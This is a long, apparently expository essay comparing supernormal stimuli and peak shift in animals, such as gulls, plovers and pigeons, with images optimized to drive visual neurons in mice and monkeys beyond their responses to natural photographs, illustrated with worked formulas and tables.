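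When the natural object is another animal, it may evolve toward the exaggerated form. If female widowbirds prefer tails longer than any male has, a male with a slightly longer tail than his rivals gains mates, and tails should lengthen until the harm from growing or carrying them outweighs the benefit. Lindsay and colleagues argue that a bias in the receiver is enough to start this process and keep it going, and that biologists should perhaps treat it as the default explanation for ornaments. On this view, some exaggerated natural features began as supernormal stimuli, and the preference that remains today is for exaggeration that would harm males more than it helped them.

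### Responses that keep rising

Peak shift moves the strongest response a short distance, and beyond that point the response falls. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, note that Hanson's pigeons already responded much less at 530 nm than at 540. Male fritillaries, by contrast, preferred faster flicker right up to the fastest their eyes could register. Subtracting one bell curve from another cannot produce a preference that keeps rising like this, because both curves, and therefore their difference, fall to zero far from their centres.

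In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments from ethology and psychology and found two main shapes of gradient. On some dimensions, a change redistributes a constant amount of stimulation over the sense organs. Changing the wavelength of light, for example, makes some receptors more active and others less. These gradients peak close to familiar stimuli, and the response at the peak is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus. On other dimensions, such as the loudness of a sound, the total stimulation changes. These gradients often keep rising across the tested range, and some novel stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than familiar ones.

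Their 1999 paper gives a reason for the difference. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe a stimulus $s$ by the activity $s_i$ that it causes in each receptor cell $i$. They then measure how far it overlaps with the stimulus that the animal responds to, $s^{+}$, and with the one it ignores, $s^{-}$. The predicted ranking of stimuli depends on

$$d(s) = \sum_i s_i\, s_i^{+} - \sum_i s_i\, s_i^{-} = \sum_i s_i\,(s_i^{+} - s_i^{-})$$

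The animal should respond more to whichever stimulus has the larger $d$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rewarded sound drives four cells at 0.5 each and a quieter, unrewarded sound drives them at 0.3. Every cell then has a weight of 0.2, so $d$ is 0.24 for the quiet sound and 0.40 for the rewarded one. For a louder sound that drives the cells at 0.7, $d$ is 0.56, although the animal has never heard it. As loudness increases, $d$ keeps growing until the cells cannot fire any faster. It does not keep growing this way with wavelength, because moving further along the spectrum eventually weakens the response of the receptors with positive weights.

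An experiment with rats shows that this is more than a tendency to react strongly to strong stimuli. Huff and colleagues trained two groups with noise at 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding the quieter noise in one group and the louder in the other. Both groups responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, whichever was louder. The most attractive intensity therefore depends on what the animal has to ignore. If it has to ignore the louder noise, the model predicts that a noise can be supernormal only by being quieter than the rewarded one. The direction also varies among animals in the wild. Male grayling butterflies chased darker paper females more, while herring gulls preferred the lighter of two grey dummy eggs. The gulls' preference did not extend reliably to pure white, which is one of several cases where responding rises less steadily than the model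 predicts.

Size is harder to explain. A larger egg excites more receptors, but the extra ones lie outside the image of a normal egg, and the formula gives them no weight if the bird has only seen eggs at one distance. A real gull sees its eggs from many distances and angles, which would spread the positive weights over a wider area and favour a bigger dummy. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what the bird has seen, which nobody has recorded.

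An animal's response may also keep increasing along a dimension because the animal has learned a rule. Livesey and McLaren trained people to sort two similar greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, and then tested them on 15 hues. Early in the test, people were most accurate with colours a little beyond the trained ones and less accurate with the extremes, as in peak shift. Later, accuracy increased all the way to the extremes. In a second experiment, the early peak was related to people's inability to say how the two greens differed. Once they could think "the bluer one goes on the right", they found the bluest colour easiest to sort. Butterflies presumably don't put flicker rates into words, but the result shows that the shape of a gradient isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

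### Do results from training apply to inherited responses?

Hanson's pigeons learned their preference over days, whereas a newly hatched gull chick pecks at a red rod with almost no experience. In their 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude that this difference matters little. They found much the same patterns of generalization in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and in both learned and inherited responses. They also found no difference in principle between what psychologists call peak shift and what ethologists call supernormal stimulation. Their model treats the two alike by design, since it starts with an animal that already responds to one stimulus and not to another, whether through learning or evolution.

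Some evidence suggests that a gradient can exist without the experience that would normally shape it. According to *Attention & Categorization*, Riley and Leuin raised birds in light of a single wavelength, 589 nm, and trained them to peck at a disk of that colour. When the birds first saw other colours, they pecked more at 569 nm than at 550 nm, so they treated the nearer colour as more similar without ever having compared colours. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel ran the equivalent experiment with sound and found flat gradients, with no preference for tones near the familiar one. Animals without such experience may therefore have graded responses in one sense but not in another. In both experiments, though, the animals learned the response itself, so the colour result shows that similarity between colours can be built in, but not that an inherited response has a shifted peak.

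The strongest reason for doubt is that training history affects how an animal generalizes, even when the trained responses end up the same. Pigeons that learn a discrimination without making errors perform it well but show no peak shift. Ghirlanda and Enquist concede a similar point about blocking. An animal rewarded first for responding to a light, and then for responding to the light together with a tone, responds less to the tone alone than one trained only on the two together, even if both respond equally to the combination. If two ways of training an animal can lead to different generalization, evolution may not produce the same generalization as either.

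Nobody trained the ancestors of gulls, so we don't know which stimulus corresponded to Hanson's unrewarded light. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that it was the background of the nest. Exaggerating every difference between a ringed plover's egg and the brownish-grey sand around it gives a paler egg with darker spots, which is what Koehler and Zagarus's plovers preferred. The explanation is attractive, but it was proposed after the result was known, and we could explain almost any preference if we were free to choose what the bird is supposed to be avoiding. Ghirlanda and Enquist call their conclusion provisional and propose a test whose outcome isn't already known. If they are right, plovers should respond less to a plain egg the colour of the sand than to a normal one, and less still to a dark egg with light spots.

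The rejected stimulus is easier to identify in zebra finches. Young males learn from their parents what a female looks like, and the parents' beaks differ in colour. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite work by Vos, who found that males preferred a beak colour shifted from their mother's in the direction away from their father's. Peak shift predicts this preference, which matters for reproduction, and the unrewarded stimulus was known beforehand. But the finches learned the preference, as adult gulls may have learned some of their preferences for eggs. For responses that appear before an animal has had any chance to learn, such as a chick's first pecks at a red rod, we can only say that the outcome resembles that of peak shift.

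## How far beyond natural images can an optimized image drive a neuron?

Baerends's group offered nesting gulls two eggs at a time and took many breeding seasons to work out what the gulls preferred. Researchers can test a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex with thousands of pictures in one session, and a computer can use the responses to design the next pictures. If the researchers have a network that models the neuron's response, the computer can use the network's weights to work out how to change a picture to increase that response. Otherwise, it can breed new pictures from those that make the neuron fire most.

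### Gradient ascent through a fitted network

Researchers can run gradient ascent directly on an artificial neuron because they know its weights, but for a living neuron they first have to build an artificial model of it. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) did this for neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. V1 is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and textbooks describe its cells as detectors of simple edges.

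On the first day, the team showed each of five mice 5,000 greyscale photographs for half a second each. They showed another 100 photographs ten times each to measure how much the responses to the same photograph varied. They recorded from more than 2,000 neurons per mouse by imaging calcium, which rises inside a cell when it fires. Then they trained a network to predict each neuron's response to a picture. The network also received the animal's pupil size, eye position and running speed, because a mouse moves its eyes and its V1 responses vary with its state. Across all neurons, the network reached about 78% of the accuracy that the variability of the responses allowed.

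A program then used the network to find an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. It started from random noise and repeated one step until the image stopped changing:

$$x_{t+1} = B_t\Bigl[\,x_t + \eta\,L\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\nabla_x\,\hat r_k(x_t)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\hat r_k(x_t)$ is the response that network $k$ predicts for it. The gradient $\nabla_x \hat r_k$ gives how much that prediction would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The team trained four copies of the network from different random starting points and averaged their gradients to reduce the effect of any one copy's quirks. The filter $L$ removes the finest detail from the gradient, and the blur $B_t$ slightly smooths the new image, by less at each step. Together they act as an image prior.

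On the following days, the researchers found the same cells again under the microscope and tested them with the optimized images. This test was necessary because a network trained on photographs may make wrong predictions for images unlike any photograph. Gradient ascent makes such errors more likely to matter because it searches for images with high predicted responses, and some predictions are high only because of the network's errors.

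A network can be mistaken in this way even if it predicts responses to photographs almost as well as the noise allows. In a conference abstract, Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) warns that such accuracy may come from chance correlations in the data. Wang proposes a stricter test, in which researchers alter a picture until the model predicts a chosen level of firing, then check whether the real neuron fires at that level. Recording a neuron's response to an optimized image applies this test at the top of the neuron's range.

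### Genetic search guided by the neuron's firing

The genetic search works without a model of the cell. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of their January preprint, describes the procedure. The first pictures are blurred grey textures. In each generation, the monkey sees every generated picture once, for a tenth of a second, mixed with 40 reference pictures such as faces, places and line drawings. The lists of numbers that generate the ten best pictures carry over unchanged. To make each new list, the program chooses two parent lists based on how far the cell's responses to their pictures lie above or below the generation's average. The new list takes about three-quarters of its numbers from one parent and the rest from the other, and each number then has a one-in-four chance of a random change.

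If $z_i$ is the score of picture $i$ in standard deviations, its probability of selection as a parent is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{0.5\,z_i}}{\sum_j e^{0.5\,z_j}}$$

A picture two standard deviations above the average is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. Such mild selection suits a noisy measurement. A cell may fire strongly at a mediocre picture by chance, but if that picture gets into the top ten, the monkey sees it again in the next generation and the program scores it again.

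Ponce and colleagues checked that the search finds what a cell responds to by running it six times in the V1 of one monkey, where they could measure each site's preferred edge orientation independently with striped patterns. The orientations in the final images had an average correlation of 0.59 with those measurements, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the pairings.

The search may not find the image that drives a neuron most strongly. Xiao and Kreiman found that in artificial networks, searches from ten different random starting populations reached similar final activations. But in later layers, searches that started from a unit's 20 best photographs reached higher activations than those that started from its 20 worst, so the ordinary search had not found the best image in those layers. The same may be true for cells late in the visual pathway, where the search runs for fewer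 than 250 generations if the monkey stops holding its gaze.

Ponce and colleagues also compared the two methods at two recording sites in one monkey. They fitted a model to each site's responses to photographs, using features from a late layer of AlexNet, a network that classifies images. They used three versions of gradient ascent through these models to produce new images, then showed the monkey these images and the "evolved images" from the genetic search at least 25 times each. The evolved images evoked stronger responses. The models had predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but they overestimated responses to the gradient-ascent images and underestimated responses to the evolved ones.

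That test was small, and its model was a simple readout from a network trained for another purpose. Later models predict better. In a 2023 preprint, Cowley and colleagues trained a group of networks directly on recordings from V4, an area midway along the visual pathway. The networks predicted V4 responses about 50% more accurately than models built on networks trained for other tasks. The team then compressed them into models that were equally accurate with 5,000 times fewer parameters, and used these smaller models to make maximizing images. They report that the models' stimulus preferences matched those of the real V4 neurons.

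### Against 1.4 million photographs

Ponce and colleagues first tried the genetic search on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. They chose 100 units in each of four layers, evolved an image for each unit over 500 generations, and compared the final image with every photograph in ImageNet. Most of the evolved images activated their unit more strongly than any photograph did. The evolved image for the honeycomb output unit activated it about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph.

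The search can be checked in the first layer of the network, where a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The best possible image sets each pixel to its maximum where the weight is positive and to zero where it is negative. The evolved images resembled these exact solutions. The best images for later layers cannot be calculated this way, so the search results there cannot be compared with a known optimum.

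Xiao and Kreiman extended the test to several other networks. For the vast majority of units, an optimized image again produced a stronger response than every photograph tested. The margin was larger in late layers than in early or output layers.

These comparisons are the cleanest available because an artificial unit gives the same response every time and doesn't tire. They also include the photographs that trained CaffeNet. But the size of the margin doesn't carry over to living cells, whose firing rates are limited. The honeycomb result also shows that a large enough collection of ordinary photographs contained one about 70% as effective as an image made specially for the unit.

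### Monkey inferotemporal cortex

The inferotemporal cortex is a late stage of the visual pathway, where many cells respond to faces, bodies or objects. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments there in six monkeys, each recording from one neuron or a small group. Firing in response to the evolved images rose significantly during 45 of the experiments. The average rise per animal ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second.

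That result shows that the search works, but a search that begins with blurred grey textures could improve greatly without ever matching a photograph. To compare evolved images with natural ones, the team took the highest response to each kind. The two maxima differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and an evolved image produced the higher response in 24 of these, just over half of all the experiments. In the other 21, the difference could have been due to chance.

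In one of the few experiments where natural images drove a recording site more strongly than evolved images did, the best photographs showed an animal-care worker, whom the monkey saw every day, in a protective mask and gown. The site fired on average only four more spikes per second to these photographs than to the evolved images, which somewhat resembled the masked figure.

The way the team estimated maximum responses could favour the evolved images. They pooled the responses to single showings, resampled them many times and averaged the highest response in each sample. A cell's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, so the highest reading tends to rise with the number of readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best photograph and the late evolved images are equally effective, each making a cell fire at 50 spikes per second on average, with a standard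 deviation of 20. If the monkey sees the photograph four times, the highest reading will average about 71. If it sees a thousand late evolved images, nearly all alike, the highest reading will average about 115.

Four showings per photograph is realistic for the largest set, because 250 generations with 40 reference pictures each would run through its 2,550 photographs about four times. Other strong photographs would reduce the bias, and so would the smaller set of 108 pictures used in some experiments, since each of those could appear about 90 times. The team's significance test compared the observed gap with gaps between random samples from all the readings. It cannot distinguish a more effective picture from one that appeared more often.

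The usual remedy is to select pictures using one set of readings and compare them using a second set. The team did this for the cell that responded to monkeys and monkey faces. Two days after the search, they presented the 2,550 photographs and the best evolved image from each of 210 generations, and averaged the cell's responses over 10 to 12 showings of each. The late evolved images still produced the larger responses, even though the photographs now had more chances of an inflated average because there were about twelve times as many of them. This test is more convincing than the count of 25 experiments, though it concerns a single cell.

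A larger collection might have contained better photographs. The team could not show a monkey 100,000 pictures in one session, so they used AlexNet to select some. From collections of about 60,000 and 100,300 photographs, they picked the ten whose activations in one AlexNet layer were most similar to those of a cell's evolved image, ten of middling similarity and the ten least similar. They tested these photographs and the evolved images in three monkeys, recording from the same sites within the same session. Cells responded most to the evolved images, then to the most similar photographs, and least to the rest. The result extends the baseline well beyond the photographs shown, but only if images with similar AlexNet activations also produce similar responses in the cell. The method would have missed a photograph that the cell responds to strongly for some other reason.

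The search also worked when it scored images by the average firing across an array of up to 32 sites. Firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of sites in the three monkeys tested, so one picture can excite many neighbouring neurons at once.

#### Less tolerance for changes in size and position

Inferotemporal cells usually keep their preferences when a picture moves, shrinks or turns, a property called invariance. Ponce and colleagues tested it in two monkeys with three photographs and three evolved images, each shown at three positions, three sizes and four angles. They ranked the pictures by response under each condition, and the rankings agreed better for the photographs than for the evolved images. They concluded that invariance may depend on how strongly the test picture drives the neuron, and that a neuron may be least tolerant of changes to its strongest stimuli.

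A simpler explanation may be that the three evolved images differed less in effectiveness than the three photographs. A small change in response could then reverse the order of the evolved images but not of the photographs. The evolved images all came from the final generation and were presumably about equally effective. The photographs were the closest, a middling and the farthest match to the evolved image, so the cell's responses to them were probably far apart. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would need photographs as close together in effectiveness as the evolved images.

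If the finding holds, an evolved image's advantage over a photograph in driving the neuron would apply at the size and position used in the search, and might shrink if the image moved. A gull, by contrast, can roll a large dummy egg towards its nest while the egg's image on its retina keeps changing, so the egg must remain attractive over a range of views.

### Mouse primary visual cortex

Walker and Sinz compared optimized images with better-chosen photographs than most studies did. After the first recordings, they searched 5,000 new photographs for the best natural patch for each neuron, cut to the size and position of its optimized image and adjusted to the same contrast. They then compared the responses of 150 neurons in one mouse to several alternatives, including the full photograph each natural patch came from and the best Gabor patch, a set of stripes that fades out at the edges and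 is the textbook stimulus for V1.

| Alternative to the optimized image | Neurons that responded more to the optimized image | Of these, significantly | Neurons that responded significantly more to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph containing that patch | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The optimized images easily beat the Gabor patches, but they beat natural patches for fewer neurons. Of the 150 neurons, 52 responded significantly more to the optimized image, 11 responded significantly more to the best natural patch, and 87 showed no significant difference. If the two kinds of image were equally effective for every neuron, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction. Both counts are higher than that, so a few neurons probably did respond more to the natural patch.

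The best natural patches also closely resembled the optimized images. Both contained sharp corners, curves and checkered textures, which suggests that the optimized images did not depend on features absent from natural scenes.

The team chose neurons that responded reliably and that their networks predicted well, giving priority to those that a complex network predicted much better than a linear one. Optimized images are most likely to work for such neurons, so they might work for a smaller share of a random sample of V1 neurons.

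### Area V4

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo applied the fitted-network method to monkey V4 in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), recording at sites where an electrode picked up several neurons at once. They called the goal of pushing a site's firing above the highest rate that natural images had produced "stretch". Stretch is measured as a percentage above the response to the best natural image tested, so it depends on the photographs as much as on the optimized image. Adding a more effective photograph would lower the percentage without any change in the neurons.

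More recently, Willeke and colleagues report the same kind of advantage for single V4 neurons in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*. They recorded from more than 1,200 neurons in two monkeys and used a network trained to classify images, with a readout fitted to each neuron, as their model. In some sessions, they picked the neurons whose responses the model predicted best, made optimized images for them and tested these on the same day. They compared these images with the seven natural patches that the model ranked highest out of 5,000, matching size, position and contrast as in the mouse study. The optimized images again produced stronger responses on average, although the natural patches resembled them.

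The test covered 55 neurons, all from one monkey. One reviewer of the preprint pointed to this small sample and to the modest average correlation of 0.43 between predicted and recorded responses across the full set. Both reviewers noted that the team had tried only one network architecture, so the optimized images might partly reflect that network. The recordings from real neurons partly answer this criticism, because an image that exploited a quirk found only in the model would not have made them fire. Another model might still have found a stronger image, natural or synthetic.

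Simulations suggest that a picture can drive a neuron to the top of its natural response range without fine adjustment of the pixels. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) starts from verbal descriptions of the features that V1 and V4 neurons respond to, such as a round, glossy, eye-like shape. A text-to-image generator draws a picture from each description, and a program then adjusts the picture's placement. According to models of the neurons, these pictures drove them to the extremes of their responses to natural images. Random pictures adjusted in the same way were less effective. Nobody recorded from the neurons for this test, so errors in the models could have affected the results.

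### Contrast and tiredness

Many visual neurons fire more as contrast rises. An optimized image could therefore win simply by being bolder than a photograph, just as the plovers' favourite dummy eggs had both a paler ground and darker spots than real ones. Walker and Sinz guarded against this by giving all the pictures the same average brightness and the same root-mean-square contrast, which is the standard deviation of the pixel values:

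$$C = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average brightness and $n$ is the number of pixels. Two pictures with equal $C$ can still differ in how much fine and coarse detail they contain. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a stricter method for V4. It treats an image as a sum of wave patterns and fixes the strength of each at its average over 10,000 photographs. The program can then only shift the waves relative to one another, so an optimized image cannot drive a neuron harder by having more fine texture than photographs usually have.

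Matching contrast strengthens the claim that an optimized image is more effective than a photograph, but limits it to photographs of equal contrast. A photograph at its original, higher contrast might be more effective than either. Ponce and colleagues do not describe any such matching, so bolder colours or edges may partly explain why their evolved images drove neurons more strongly than photographs did.

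A neuron's response to a picture can weaken with repetition, an effect called adaptation. Tinbergen's gull chicks posed a similar problem, because they lost interest in the red-patched head after seeing it so often. The genetic search repeats the same reference pictures, while most of the evolved images are new. In the cell that responded most strongly to monkeys, firing to the evolved images rose by about 52 spikes per second during the search, while firing to the reference pictures fell by about 16. Comparing the two at the end of the session would have exaggerated the difference.

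The effect was smaller in most other experiments. The response to reference pictures changed significantly in only 15 of the 46, and the average change for each animal ranged from a fall of 11 spikes per second to a rise of 9. The team also used each cell's maximum response over the whole session, so a photograph could produce its highest response early, before the cell had adapted. Adaptation might even lower the responses to evolved images, since the late ones share so many features that showing them is in effect showing one picture repeatedly.

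### How rare is a photograph that matches?

No experiment can test every natural image, so "beyond any natural image" can only mean beyond the ones tested. How much this matters depends on how quickly strong responses become rare. Walker and Sinz report figures for 5,000 natural patches, based on the network's predictions. On average over the 150 neurons, only 1.6% of the patches reached half the response to the optimized image, and 0.04%, or two patches, reached three-quarters of it.

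The share fell by a factor of 40 between these two levels. If it fell by the same factor again over the last quarter, one patch in 100,000 would be as effective as the optimized image. The true share is probably smaller, because the decline seems to steepen as the response rises. Even so, a mouse that shifted its gaze once a second would see 100,000 views in about 28 waking hours. This is a rough extrapolation from a model, and few of those views would have the right contrast in the right place, but the estimate makes it risky to assume that a mouse never sees anything that effective.

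A randomly chosen photograph may be less likely to drive an inferotemporal cell strongly, because these cells often require a particular combination of shapes and colours. Researchers can test whether an image has to look unnatural to drive a cell strongly by using a generator of realistic images, which can produce far more variations than a collection of photographs contains.

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce ran two searches at once on the same sites in two monkeys. One used the type of generator from the earlier experiments, which tends to produce textures and shapes without recognizable objects. The other used BigGAN, which draws photorealistic animals and things. The results depended on the area:

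| Area | Texture searches that raised firing | Object searches that raised firing | Stronger final images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | textures |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | textures |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | no significant difference |

In the inferotemporal sites where both searches succeeded, the two kinds of final image produced almost identical firing. Among the pictures the searches found, then, realistic ones can be as effective as strange ones for many of these cells. This weakens the argument that the evolved images drove inferotemporal cells so hard because they were unlike photographs. Actual photographs might still not do as well, because BigGAN's pictures are also synthetic and the search tailored them to the cell.

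BigGAN's failure in V1 is harder to interpret. Those cells may respond best to patterns that seldom occur in pictures of objects, or BigGAN may be unable to put a plain edge or texture in the part of the image the cell responds to. Wang and Ponce found that BigGAN was much worse than the older texture generator at reproducing arbitrary photographs. In artificial networks, the texture generator also produced higher activations in every layer they tested, including the output layer that labels objects.

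## Do both effects come from the way detectors are learned?

If Staddon is right, natural selection doesn't correct an animal's response to objects it never meets. Similarly, training corrects a network only for its errors on the training pictures. The gull's preference for a giant egg and the neuron's response to an optimized image could therefore have the same cause. On this hypothesis, selection or training shapes a detector's output for the inputs that occur, and the output may keep rising outside that range.

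Whether the output does keep rising depends on the shape of the detector's response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector must respond to males with a tail length of 4 and ignore those with a tail length of 2. Either of these formulas would do the job, with $L$ as the tail length:

$$r_{\text{rising}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2L-6)}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{bell}} = e^{-(L-4)^2/2}$$

| Tail length | Rising detector | Bell-shaped detector |
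|---|---|---|
| 2 (must ignore) | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 4 (must respond) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 5 (never occurs) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 6 (never occurs) | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Both detectors separate the two lengths that occur, so training on those lengths gives no strong reason to favour either. Only the rising detector has a supernormal stimulus, so the hypothesis needs evidence that real detectors' responses keep rising beyond the normal range. It also needs evidence that learning or selection is responsible, because an optimized image can produce a stronger response than any photograph for a much simpler reason.

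### An advantage that needs no learning

The simplest detector is a weighted sum of its inputs, like a unit in the first layer of CaffeNet:

$$r = w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of $d$ numbers, and $w$ is the list of weights. Suppose both are vectors of length 1, meaning the squares of the numbers in each add up to 1. The response then depends only on the angle between $x$ and $w$. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the ideal input is $w$ itself.

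Now suppose an experimenter doesn't know $w$ and tries $N$ inputs in random directions. In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given one. The share of directions that give a response above $t$ shrinks roughly as $(1-t^2)^{(d-1)/2}$. The best of $N$ inputs should lie near the value of $t$ where that share is one in $N$, which gives

$$t_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{1 - N^{-2/(d-1)}}$$

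For a million random inputs, the results are:

| Dimensions | Best response among a million inputs | Ideal response divided by best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 6.1 |

In 1,000 dimensions, the ideal input produces about six times the best response in the sample. The approximation slightly overestimates the sample's best response, which would average closer to 0.15. Trying more inputs hardly helps. The experimenter would need about $10^{62}$ inputs to find one with a response of 0.5.

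Learning plays no part in this. The weights could come from a random-number generator, and the ideal input would have the same advantage.

This argument doesn't explain the giant egg. Suppose eggs vary in four features and a gull has seen a thousand of them. In four dimensions, a thousand random directions would include one that gives over 99% of the ideal response, so a dummy egg could barely improve on it. The formula also fixes the length of every input vector, whereas a giant egg is stronger than any natural stimulus. The number of dimensions alone might therefore explain the image result, but the egg result needs a response that keeps rising beyond the natural range.

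Photographs leave a much smaller gap than random inputs do. The evolved image for CaffeNet's honeycomb unit activated it only about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph did. By the formula, random inputs would leave a gap that small if images had about 40 dimensions, but each generated image has nearly 200,000. The formula is for a simple weighted sum of pixels, which the honeycomb unit isn't, so the figure of 40 is only a rough indication of how far photographs are from random.

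The difference has several causes. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and the same kinds of edges and surfaces recur from scene to scene, so photographs vary mostly along a small number of directions. Training also fits a detector's weights to patterns in the photographs, and ImageNet has a category for honeycombs. The best photograph should therefore be closer to the ideal input for a trained detector than for one with random weights. In a living cell, the limit on firing rate narrows the gap further.

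Ponce and colleagues used AlexNet to search for photographs similar to their evolved images, comparing the activations of 4,096 units. For the 100 photographs most similar to each evolved image, the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, with a median of 0.36. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 100,000 random directions would have a correlation of only about 0.07. The photographs were therefore much closer to the evolved images than chance would predict, but still differed from them substantially.

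Even a bell-shaped detector can leave a large gap if the input has many dimensions. Give it a preferred input $c$ of length 1 and let its response fall with distance from $c$:

$$r = e^{-|x-c|^2/2}$$

In 1,000 dimensions, the best of a million random inputs has a match of about 0.17 with $c$ and produces a response of about 0.43. The response at $c$ is 1, which is 2.3 times as large, even though this detector's response doesn't keep rising in any direction. A bell-shaped detector has no supernormal stimulus only if the natural inputs include something close to its centre. They probably do in four dimensions, but they may not in 1,000, even if the centre is an ordinary object that the experimenter happened not to test.

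Ponce and colleagues also tested the genetic search on artificial units that each had a single preferred image, and the search recovered that image. So an optimized image that excites a detector more than any photograph does doesn't show whether the detector's response is open-ended. To find out, an experimenter has to vary a known feature and see where, if anywhere, the response peaks.

### Face cells and exaggerated features

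Cartoon faces make this possible in monkeys, as painted eggs did in gulls. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) recorded from the middle face patch, a small region of inferotemporal cortex where nearly all cells respond more to faces than to other objects. Their cartoon face had 19 adjustable features, such as the distance between the eyes, each with 11 settings. All the features changed at random every 117 milliseconds. Of 272 cells, 90% were sensitive to at least one feature, and those cells were sensitive to about three on average.

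The researchers plotted each cell's firing rate against the setting of each feature that affected it. In 62% of these tuning curves, the peak was at one end of the range. Peaks at the most extreme setting were six times as common as peaks at the setting next to it, although the two settings looked much alike. Some extremes were unnatural, with eyes that nearly merged or touched the edges of the face, and head proportions outside those of any living primate. Two-thirds of the curves that peaked at one end had their lowest point at the other, and on average these were almost straight lines.

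A bell-shaped detector centred on a typical face would peak near the middle of the range, so most of these cells don't fit that description. Freiwald and colleagues considered two other explanations. The cells might have been responding to the change from the previous setting, which tends to be larger for an extreme setting than for a middle one, but the previous setting significantly affected the response in only 7 of the 514 cases tested. Odd-looking features might also have caught the monkeys' attention, but then the response should have risen at both ends of the range, since both look odd.

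The effect of one feature also depended little on the setting of another, which recalls Seitz's rule of heterogeneous summation. Across 771 pairs of features that affected the same cell, adding the effects of the two features predicted the cell's response to the combination almost as well as multiplying them did. The average correlations were 0.88 for adding and 0.89 for multiplying.

But the cells' responses to a feature also depended on the rest of the face. When the researchers removed everything except the feature being tested, 14 of 49 cells lost their sensitivity to it. On average, a feature's effect was 2.2 times as large in a whole face as it was alone. By contrast, gull chicks pecked at Tinbergen's red rod even though the rod had no head attached.

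Other researchers exaggerated whole faces. Giese and Leopold (2005), in *Physiologically inspired neural model for the encoding of face spaces*, analysed recordings that Leopold and colleagues had made from 157 neurons farther forward in the inferotemporal cortex. The pictures came from a program that blends laser scans of human heads. It made each caricature by increasing the difference between one woman's face and the average of 50 female faces:

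$$f = \bar f + \lambda\,(f_n - \bar f)$$

Here $f_n$ describes the individual face and $\bar f$ the average. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original face, a higher value gives a caricature, and a value between 0 and 1 gives a face closer to the average.

Giese and Leopold compared the recordings with two simulated populations of face cells. In one, each unit had a bell-shaped response around a particular face it had learned. In the other, each unit responded to the difference between a face and the average. With $u$ for the features of the face shown, $m$ for those of the average face and $n$ for the unit's preferred direction, the simplest version is

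$$v = \frac{C}{2}\,\bigl[\,|u-m| + (u-m)\cdot n\,\bigr]$$

where $C$ is a constant. The first term grows with distance from the average in any direction, and the second grows only in the preferred direction. Doubling the difference from the average doubles the response.

| | Recorded neurons | Units that respond to the difference from average | Bell-shaped units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves that rise with exaggeration | 78% | 76% | 29% |
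| Tuning curves with a peak or low point in the middle | 19% | 26% | 37% |

The bell-shaped units did so badly because they had learned ordinary faces, so a caricature lay farther from most of their centres than the original did. Their failure doesn't rule out bell curves centred on exaggerated faces, and Giese and Leopold note that their successful model is mathematically equivalent to a set of units tuned to exaggerated examples. If the centre is far enough away, one side of a bell curve looks like a ramp. The cells' responses might therefore keep rising with exaggeration, or peak beyond the exaggerations they were shown, somewhat as a pigeon's response peaks beyond the rewarded colour.

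The figure of 78% also shows that the cells weren't simple linear detectors. If each cell measured position along a single line through the average face, exaggerating a face would move it up the line for some cells and down for others, so about half the curves would rise. The extra rising curves suggest that many of these cells also respond to how unusual a face is in any respect.

### A linear code for faces

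The clearest evidence for linear detectors comes from Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, who found that a face cell's firing rate is proportional to a face's position along a single axis. They marked 58 points, such as the corners of the eyes, on each of 200 photographs. From these they derived 25 numbers that describe the shape of a face and 25 that describe its appearance once the shape has been made standard. A later paper, *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, writes the result as

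$$r = c \cdot f + c_0$$

where $f$ is the list of 50 numbers, $c$ is the cell's tuning axis and $c_0$ is a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the linear detector described above.

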